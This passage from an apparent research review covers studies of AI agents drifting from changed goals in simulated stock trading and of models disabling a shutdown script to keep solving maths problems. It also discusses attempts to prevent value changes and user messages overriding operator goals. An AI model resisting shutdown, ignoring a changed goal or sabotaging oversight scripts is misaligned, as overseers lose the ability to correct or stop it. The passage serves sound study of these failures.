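Here $\psi_e$ is the fraction of the portfolio that still serves the temporary goal at the end, and $\psi_b$ is the corresponding fraction for an agent that had only the main goal from the start. If the first agent ends with 40 per cent of its money in high-emission shares and the second with 5 per cent, the score is 0.35.

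GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases did not drift in any of 240 runs, but it kept a few of the wrong shares in the hardest conditions. All the models drifted more by keeping old shares than by buying the wrong new ones. An agent can therefore pursue its new goal in each new decision and still fail to undo what it did for the old one.

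To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with filler text of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so the length of the context was not the main cause. When they instead replaced the agent's own messages from that phase with random text, drift increased with the number of such messages. This suggests that the agents tend to continue whatever pattern of behaviour is in their context, even a meaningless one. The researchers call the evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

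### A system prompt rewritten in the middle of a run

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated these tests with newer models and added one that comes close to replacing a reward function. An agent spent 15 steps maximising profit. The researchers then changed its goal to minimising emissions by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of its context. They sent no message about the change, and the agent's earlier messages and trades stayed in the context.

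The GPT-5 models and Gemini 2.5 Flash reliably pursued the new goal at once. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched when it could reason before acting, but its standard version and Qwen3-235B consistently kept pursuing profit. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models that failed had overlooked the edit or chosen to follow their earlier behaviour.

To succeed, a model had to average more than 0.8 over the last ten steps, on a scale from 0 for pure profit-seeking to 1 for the new goal. This was strict enough that a model that took two steps to respond to the edit and then behaved perfectly would average exactly 0.8 and fail. The strictness probably affected few results, since nearly every run followed one goal or the other almost perfectly.

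Replacing the model doesn't necessarily remove the old behaviour either. In another test, newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted from its goal. Several continued the drift, although they had resisted the same pressure when they started with a clean context. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal in the system prompt. When the run also included a change of goal after 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the system prompt's goal. Most of the others invested new money correctly but kept the old shares.

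The effect of an instruction also depends on whether it is in the system prompt or a user message. Menon and colleagues gave each model one goal in the system prompt and the opposite goal in a user message immediately after it. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 followed the system prompt in every run, but the Gemini models usually followed the user message. An operator may therefore fail to change GPT-5.1's goal with a user message, and any user may be able to replace the goal an operator set for a Gemini agent.

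The results for most models were less dramatic in a simulated emergency department, where the agents had to put patients in order. The researchers suggest this task was simpler because it required only sorting. Each stock-trading experiment used ten random starting conditions, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

### When a model avoids being shut down

An agent that keeps following an old request may have misread the new one, so researchers who want to test whether an agent accepts a change have to give it a way to prevent that change. Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a way to prevent shutdown in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). A model solved simple maths problems on a computer and used a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, it received a message that the next use of this command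 would run a shutdown script. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it managed to answer later problems, for example by disabling the script.

Some models did this in most runs under certain instructions, while others rarely or never did. Their behaviour depended on whether they had an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown, how strongly it was worded, and whether it was in the system prompt or a user message.

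Researchers disagree about the explanation. The models may have been trying to preserve themselves, or their instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown may have conflicted. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the test in 2025 and also saw Gemini 2.5 Pro interfere with the shutdown script. When they made clear that the shutdown took priority over the problems, all the models they tested complied. In Palisade's own later tests, clearer instructions reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it in every model.

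Conflicting instructions are the more convincing explanation for models that comply once the priority is clear. But an operator who forgets to state the priority could still lose control of the agent. A model that disables a script so that it can finish its maths problems resembles the planner that blocks a door so that it can go on sorting parcels, and neither needs a wish to survive to act this way.

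*Revisiting the shutdown problem* accepts that some current systems may resist shutdown in some situations, but argues that most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence *against* widespread resistance. It also doubts that the findings are strong evidence about cases where the request and the reasons for it are clear. Finally, it distinguishes resistance in a test like this from the much stronger claim that future systems will resist shutdown when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. This distinction seems right, because the stronger claim needs evidence about systems that understand what is at stake.

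Resisting a changed goal is a different failure from exceeding the authorised scope of a task, which an agent can do while its goal stays the same. It also differs from resisting shutdown, since an agent might resist shutdown and still accept a new goal. Arike and colleagues cite Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), who found that language models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values even though no prompt told them to. Those changes would have come through training rather than a new instruction mid-task.

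The trading agents knew from their first step that their goal would change, but they had no chance to resist because the researchers had fixed in advance when the switch would happen. Researchers could test resistance more directly by letting such an agent edit the file that contains its next instructions, while clearly ordering it not to. If it changed the file anyway, they could repeat the run with new instructions that serve the old goal equally well. An agent that was protecting its old goal should then leave the file alone.
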